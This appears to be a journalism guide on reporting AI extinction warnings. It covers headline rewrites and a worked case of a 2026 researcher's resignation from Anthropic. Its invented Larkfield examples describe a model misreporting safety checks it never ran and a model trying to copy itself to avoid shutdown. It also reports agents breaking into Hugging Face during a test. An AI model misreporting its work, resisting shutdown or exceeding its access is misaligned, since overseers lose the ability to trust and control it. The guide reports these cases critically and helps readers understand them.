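| Don't treat company staff as neutral | Apply this to campaigners and critics too |
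| Don't present people who explain limitations as "skeptics" | Don't dismiss people who explain dangers as "doomers" either |
| Don't leave the limitations to the end | Put the weakest step of the argument near the top |
| Don't call AI an inscrutable black box | Say what its developers can't explain, and that they chose to release it |

The rule about future progress needs the most care. Kapoor and Narayanan call claims about the future "mere speculation" when they come without evidence, and Columbia Journalism Review advises reporters not to believe a company's claims until somebody has validated them in the real world. These standards are sensible for a product on sale, because customers can wait for the test. But nobody can test a claim about human extinction that way, so applying the rule strictly would exclude every warning about superintelligence and every assurance that it will be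 harmless. It would also have excluded biologists' 1974 appeal for a pause in recombinant DNA research. Reporters can instead ask whether a forecast has a mechanism, some evidence for its early steps and a result that would count against it.

The rule about supervision is outdated. The articles that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in detail date from 2019 and 2021, when reporters who described software as acting on its own were usually wrong. A story about the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be less accurate if it omitted that OpenAI's agents had acted without supervision. The reporter should also say that OpenAI set up the test, so that readers don't blame only the agents.

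At the Reuters Institute conference, Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center complained that many stories make AI seem scary and complicated, which discourages people from asking how it works. She called these "big tech narratives". Some frightening stories do come from companies, but others come from researchers who have resigned from them. Kao's underlying advice is still good, and a reporter who can't explain in two sentences how the harm would happen should go back to the source.

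### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Kapoor and Narayanan also complain that widespread discussion of AI wiping out humanity overshadows current problems such as bias. The editors of *Nature* made the same argument in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes their advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If these critics are right, even an accurate story about extinction could do harm by drawing attention away from current problems.

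Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of these, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Three groups read five headlines with opening lines, one group about existential risk, one about present harms and one about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. All the participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

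The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

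One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few such results would turn up by chance. After they adjusted for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

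The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes, but they can't show the effect of months of such coverage. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, and the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Because the comparison group read no headlines, some of the differences may come from reading any news about AI.

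The experiments also measured individuals' worries, while many critics are concerned about how institutions spend their time. A newspaper with one AI reporter may have to choose between two stories, even though a person can worry about both subjects at once. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". An editor can check whether the newsroom's coverage has become so by counting its stories from the past six months. If a run of extinction stories has pushed out an investigation into a welfare algorithm, the editor should assign someone to the investigation. This doesn't require making the extinction stories less accurate or prominent.

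### Rewriting three headlines

Headline writers often use human verbs to describe AI. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far a text treats technology as human, found more of this language in news headlines than in the summaries of research papers. The most human-like headlines typically used verbs such as "say", "beat" and "fool". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" became much more common after ChatGPT's release.

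Reporters can use some active verbs to describe AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) suggests "The model outputs an answer" as a plainer version of "The model answers the question", and doesn't advise against making AI the subject of a sentence. Its other suggestion, "AI is used to create content", is worse for news because it leaves out who used the AI. Reporters should name the person or company if there was one, and otherwise describe what the model did in words that can be checked against a transcript.

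The following headlines are invented, as is Larkfield AI, the company in them.

A story about a campaign group's report ran under the headline "AI is about to wipe out humanity, experts say". The group argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. A better headline is "Superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, campaign group argues". The first headline left out the condition and implied that the danger was imminent, though the report gave no date. "Experts" also suggested that the claim came from specialists in general rather than one group. An editor who needs a shorter headline should replace "probably kill everyone" with "be deadly" before cutting the condition.

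The headline "AI could kill 8 billion people, says tech boss" comes from an interview in which Larkfield's chief executive put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 5%. "Larkfield chief puts chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2050 at 5%" is better because it includes the number and date she gave, while "could" covers anything from near certainty to one in a billion. The 8 billion is just the world's population, so it makes the claim sound bigger without adding information. If she had refused to give a number, "could" would be fair in the headline, and the story should report the refusal.

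The headline "Scheming AI lies to its creators" describes a test in which a Larkfield model reported safety checks that it had not run. This happened in 6 of 200 runs. The headline should be "AI model reported safety checks it hadn't run in 3% of company's tests". "Scheming" and "lies" describe intentions that the test did not measure. The original also left out how often this happened, so readers would probably assume that the model did it all the time. Adding "company's tests" lets them know who produced the figure.

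The picture on that story was a metal robot with glowing red eyes, though Larkfield's model is software. Kapoor and Narayanan include robot pictures among their pitfalls because such pictures suggest that AI has a body. In a story about danger, they also suggest which kind of danger to expect. A screenshot of the false report would be better than either the robot or a photograph of Larkfield's offices, because it would show readers what happened.

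### Rewriting a paragraph

Here is the opening of another invented story:

> Scientists have warned that AI is learning to escape human control. In a chilling experiment, Larkfield's newest model panicked when it discovered it was going to be shut down and decided to copy itself to another server. It did this 12 times. Experts fear the technology could wipe out humanity, but sceptics disagree.

The reporter's notes support this version:

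> A Larkfield AI model tried to copy itself to another server in 12 of 400 runs of a simulated test, the company reported on Tuesday. Larkfield had told the model to finish its task whatever happened, then let it find a message saying it would soon be switched off. The server was not real. Priya Nair, a network engineer with no ties to Larkfield, read the test records and said ordinary identity checks would probably have stopped the copy. The test did not measure whether a more capable system could get past those checks. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could threaten human survival.

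The original's first sentence presented one company's result as a general trend and credited it to "scientists". The new version names the company, Larkfield, because it has an interest in how people see its model. The new version also drops "panicked" and "decided", because the records contain only what the model wrote and did, and "chilling", because it would influence how readers feel about the test before the test is described.

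The rewrite changes "12 times" to "12 of 400 runs" and mentions the simulation and the instructions before readers can picture an escape. Nair answers a question about networks, her field. Her answer is reassuring, so the next sentence adds what it leaves out. The original's last sentence set "experts" against "sceptics", as if the sceptics were not experts. If the story has room for another paragraph, it should cover how researchers' estimates are distributed and what they disagree about.

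The rewrite is less exciting and at least 50% longer. A reporter with space for only two sentences should keep the first two, because a reader who knows the rate, the simulation and the instruction is unlikely to be badly misled.

### After publication

Kao told the Reuters Institute conference that journalists report many announcements but seldom go back to see whether the promised things happened. Warnings need follow-up too. On the day a story runs, the reporter can put three or four dates in a calendar, such as when a prediction falls due, when a company has promised a safeguard, and when outside testers expect to finish repeating an experiment. If a researcher says that models will be able to copy themselves to real servers by June, the newsroom should run a story in July whether or not they can, because following up only the predictions that come true makes sources look more reliable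 than they are.

After publication, reporters should also ask the disinterested source whether the story got the evidence right, because that source, unlike those with a stake, may not complain without being asked.

When a story turns out to be overstated, the newsroom should first work out why. If a fact was wrong when the story appeared, the story needs a correction. So does a headline that claimed more than the facts supported, although many newsrooms just change the headline without saying so. If a later study has overturned an accurate report, the story needs a dated update instead, because the reporter made no error. The same rules should apply to stories that wrongly reassured readers.

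A correction should say what the story claimed and what is true, in words that make sense to someone who reads nothing else. "This article has been updated for clarity" does neither. For the Larkfield story it might read:

> Correction, December 9: An earlier headline said that a Larkfield AI model had escaped. The model tried to copy itself in 12 of 400 runs of a simulation and never reached a real server.

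The correction belongs at the top of the article because the mistake was in the headline. The newsroom should also correct its social media posts, newsletter and any phone alert, which will have reached many people who never opened the article. Deleting a post without explanation leaves those people with the original claim. The newsroom should also tell outlets that republished the story.

Someone other than the reporter should read a correction before it goes out. The Reuters Institute's summary of its conference first credited a remark by the journalist Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi to a different speaker. The editor's note correcting the error was prompt and specific, but it misspelled her name.

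## The extinction warnings of September 2026 as a worked case

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A more senior colleague publicly agreed and put the chance above 10%. Reporters had a few hours to evaluate the claims.

### What happened, and when

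Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an interview before he posted anything. In the copy republished by To Vima, he said colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" to describe the approach of self-improving AI. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry.

He posted late that Tuesday, and CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the post. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did understand, but trusted nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

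Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, soon replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance of that happening within the next decade at above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years.

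On September 9 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". By the next day Coxon had spoken to *Wired*, *Time*, Axios and the broadcaster Megyn Kelly.

Politicians reacted almost as fast. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By September 11, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no sign of urgency among Republican leaders, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

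Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16, with Hinton among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). On September 23, lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A week later, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

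Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their legislation before Coxon's posts, so it would be wrong to write that the posts produced the bill. The sources conflict on when it was formally introduced. According to the *Journal* interview, Sanders and Casar had introduced it the week before, but Solender quotes Sanders, after the resignation, as saying they would introduce it soon. Congressional records can settle the date.

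### Why so many people saw it

Coxon's posts had 142 million views on X after about 36 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares that with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's posts drew more views mostly because of their timing, as the public had by then turned against data centres. Coxon also credited timing, but pointed to the recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments.

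Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 142 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Leike. View counts also don't measure how many people saw a post or how many agreed with it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the biggest companies, wrote on his blog Interconnects that there had been "opportunistic media coordination". The *Journal* exclusive supports that claim. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to share the posts, but offers no evidence. Asking for help with publicity is normal, and a reporter who mentions it should add that companies do the same for product launches.

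### How the wording changed

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made three different claims, and some reports mixed them up or altered them. The examples below come from Axios, The Peak, TechSpot, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

| Outlet | Published version | Original |
|---|---|---|
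| The Peak | Coxon resigned over concerns that labs "have lost control of new models" | He warned about systems that companies would build "soon" |
| TechSpot | Coxon said senior employees were more concerned | Marks wrote that |
| Fortune | "Some working on AI development" believe the warning | Coxon wrote "the people building AI" |
| Axios | All three warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade" | Only Coxon gave that date; Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036 |
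| Nolan | Coxon posted on Monday | He posted on Tuesday |

The Peak's error is the most serious because it presents a future danger as a current one. The Associated Press version is more likely to be true than what Coxon wrote, but he didn't write it. A reporter who thinks a source has overstated something should quote the overstatement and then question it.

The Fox Business headline that begins *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also includes the ten-year period, which many others left out. "Puts the chance at" would still have been better than "has". According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) on Megyn Kelly's website, Hubinger considers the danger from today's public models low, but none of these headlines mentioned that.

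### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months. Staff there must stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, so he left before he owned any. The headline's phrase "gave up his equity" could suggest that he handed back shares he already owned. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity in 2024 that he had already earned.

Coxon's sacrifice is still good evidence that he was sincere. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion, and someone who didn't believe the warning would have had a strong reason to wait two more months. Someone who disliked the job or wanted fame might also have left early, but Coxon had little reason to expect fame. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that his resignation announcement was his first post on X, and earlier warnings like it had reached far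 fewer people.

He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still holds equity in OpenAI. Its value might rise if his warning makes AI look powerful, or fall if it leads to a ban, so a story should mention the equity without guessing which way it influences him. He may also earn a living from the subject. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he was considering independent commentary or a job with an auditing or regulatory body.

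Hubinger made his comments weeks before the share sale and kept his job. Critics called the comments either a blunder or fear marketing. Telling investors that Anthropic has no plan for aligning the technology it is racing to build would probably not help sell shares, but reporters should still ask whether Hubinger owns any and whether anyone at the company approved the post.

### What Coxon could know

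Coxon worked inside two AI companies, where he heard how colleagues talked about the danger and saw how they worked. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He told Axios that models that can tell when they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of the work. He told the *Journal* that Anthropic's staff discussed their models' powerful abilities in a Slack channel, and he thought it "kind of insane" that such work happened on engineers' laptops. Other employees could confirm or deny all of this.

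Coxon was also in a position to notice wrongdoing, but he didn't allege any specific violation or release any documents. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A journalist who quotes his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" without also reporting this would lead readers to suspect a cover-up. The two statements are compatible, because Coxon thinks no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down.

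Neither Coxon nor Hubinger could know whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Axios argued that it seemed "reckless" not to take insiders seriously because they see models before the public does, but early access only lets them learn what AI can do weeks or months sooner.

Coxon gave a date for one of his forecasts, telling the *Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". A reporter should ask him what he would accept as proof that this had or hadn't happened, and plan to revisit the forecast on December 31, 2027.

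### How many of the people building AI believe it?

Evidence could settle Coxon's claim about his colleagues, but nobody has yet collected enough. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". But all three work on safety at the same company, and people who choose such work are probably more worried than those who design chips or train models, as Coxon did.

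Coxon's own posts also contain evidence against the broad version of the claim, because if many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, "the people building AI" can't include everyone there. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies agree with Coxon, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He also says that staff, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement, which might explain how a belief could become widespread whether or not it is true.

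The July open letter on pacing AI development doesn't settle the question either. More than 1,100 staff signed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), but some may have signed because they were worried about cyberattacks.

A proper answer would require an outside organisation to survey technical staff at several companies anonymously, ask them how probable they think extinction by 2030 is, and publish the response rate. Suppose 90% of staff think it is possible, but only 15% put the chance at 10% or more. Coxon's sentence would be true of nearly everyone if it meant only that they think extinction is possible, but misleading if readers took it to mean that they put the chance at 10% or more. The survey should also record seniority, to test Marks's claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they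 are". Such a survey is probably feasible, since Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August.

### Researchers who dispute the argument

The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the technical claim in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models are good at some things and poor at others. In his view the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave unsupervised for days. He points out that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work and found no high-severity incidents.

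Newport assumes that Hubinger was talking about this narrow class, but Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, and his main concern was AI that improves itself too fast for people to follow. Newport's title also unfairly presents a warning from employees as a threat from their employer.

Lambert disputes the part about self-improvement. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks human decisions and the models' uneven abilities will limit the gains. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He also admits that people who disagree with him have often been right about AI's progress.

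### The completed table

In the posts, Coxon never explains how AI would kill people, so the mechanism in the table comes partly from an NPR interview, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Huo, 2026). The condition about safety comes from *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026).

| Question | Finding | Source | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outcome? | Everyone dead; Marks adds "similarly bad outcomes" | Axios | What Marks would count as similarly bad |
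| By what mechanism? | AI improves itself, gains power and resources, and removes people who are in its way | CTech; Huo | Whether Coxon accepts the last step, which others supplied |
| By when? | End of the decade (Coxon); ten years (Hubinger); "next few years" (Marks) | Axios | Why the dates differ |
| How likely? | No figure from Coxon; above 10% from Hubinger | Axios | How Hubinger reached the figure |
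| Under what conditions? | Companies keep racing and don't solve basic safety problems | CTech; Gonzales | How much a slowdown would lower the risk |
| What does Coxon gain or lose? | Lost unvested Anthropic shares; keeps OpenAI equity | Axios | What either is worth |
| Does he allege a violation? | No, and he released no documents | Axios; Gizmodo | Whether a contract restricts him |
| What do recent incidents show? | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Huo | Whether more capable agents would seek lasting power |
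| How many builders agree? | Three named colleagues; perhaps a substantial group | Lichtenberg; Interconnects | The share of staff, especially outside safety teams |
| Who disputes the argument? | Newport and Lambert, on technical grounds | Newport; Interconnects | Whether new methods will overcome today's limits |

A reporter could have filled in most of this table by the evening of September 10.

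### Testing the critics

Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Other critics made more specific complaints, some better founded than others.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted "receipts" and objected that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. She also objected that he didn't tell the public what to do. She is right that he offered no documents. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who noted that Coxon revealed no non-public information and so was not blowing the whistle on either company. Axios and Kelly's website should therefore not have called him a whistleblower. "Former researcher" is accurate and doesn't imply that he exposed a secret.

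Forlini was less fair about remedies. Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to pace development, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Those are proposals, though he didn't explain how they would work. Forlini's demand for documents also suits an accusation of misconduct better than a forecast.

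The number caused much of the alarm. Axios explained that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect", in which a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This helps readers who would otherwise assume that the number had been calculated. But Hubinger named an outcome, a period and a minimum probability, which is more precise than researchers usually are when they speak this way. Only he can say whether he meant it as shorthand. Axios also told readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat", although Coxon had just told the *Journal* that things might be out of control within 16 months.

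In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) made a harsher attack, accusing the press of telling the public, on "zero evidence", that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Coxon published no evidence for such an outcome, and Bode quotes *The New York Times* describing the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything", which was far too strong. But Coxon's posts, as CTech quotes them, don't claim that AI is conscious. NPR's report was careful. The presenter asked how such a disaster could happen, Huo answered that "we're not there yet", and NPR disclosed that Anthropic supports it financially.

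Bode also mocks Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, without mentioning his earlier years at OpenAI. He says that Coxon had already made a small fortune, but gives no figures. Bode makes a better case against Coxon's judgement by pointing out that he told Fox News he agreed with President Trump that global warming "doomsday scenarios were overplayed". That is a reason not to treat Coxon as an authority on disasters in general, but it doesn't affect his testimony about what colleagues told him. Bode's prediction that no regulation would follow has been correct so far. In early December Sanders was still urging Congress to pass a ban, according to *Newsweek*.

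Philip Ball rejects the premise of the whole debate in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction and that reporters assume the people who make the technology must know best. He was dismayed by how little reporters asked about where the claims came from. His best example is *Newsnight*, whose presenter answered Hinton with "Wow. Oh my god" when she could have asked what the estimate was based on.

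But Ball's article undermines the idea that the industry imposed the story. It cites Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom built his reputation by running an AI company. Reporters also raised doubts, including the marketing explanation, which the Associated Press covered, but those doubts were mostly about motive. Ball is right that far fewer reports asked a researcher like Newport whether the argument was sound.

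The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* defends covering the warnings. It accepts that Hubinger's number is not a measurement and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, but argues that his view is news because Anthropic pays him to work on the problem. This is the best argument for the coverage, and it justifies a prominent story about Hubinger's belief. It applies even more to his admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which reporters can investigate. However, Hubinger wrote that the company was "not clearly on track", while The Next Web made the stronger claim that it is not on a path to finding a plan.

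### A model news item

This version uses what reporters could have known by September 10.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that surpasses people. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but nobody knows how many AI developers share this fear. He released no documents and told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He left two months before he would have received Anthropic shares, but owns OpenAI equity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making such advanced AI safe, but he considers the danger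 from today's public models low. No test can show what AI far more capable than people would do, and some computer scientists, including Cal Newport, doubt that current methods can produce it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to requests for comment on Coxon's resignation.

An editor who needs to save space should cut the last paragraph before the sentence about documents.

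### What to seek next

- From Coxon: any contract that limits what he can say, the approximate value of his OpenAI equity, and one example of a decision that he thinks a responsible company would have made differently.
- From Hubinger: the reasoning behind his estimate, what he has estimated before, and what result would bring it below 10%.
- From Anthropic: its current written plan for aligning more capable models, who approved it, and the conditions under which the company would stop training. If it disputes Hubinger's description, it should be able to show the plan.
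- From OpenAI: its response to the claim that many of its staff don't grasp the stakes, and interviews with people there who train models.
- From current and former staff outside the safety teams: whether they have heard the private fears that Coxon describes, from whom, and how often.
- From Congress: the text and filing date of the Sanders bill, a list of who attended the September 16 briefing, and the written testimony from September 30.
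- From a machine-learning researcher with no stake in either company: an assessment of whether AI that improves itself would speed up as much as Hubinger fears, and what measurements would show it happening.
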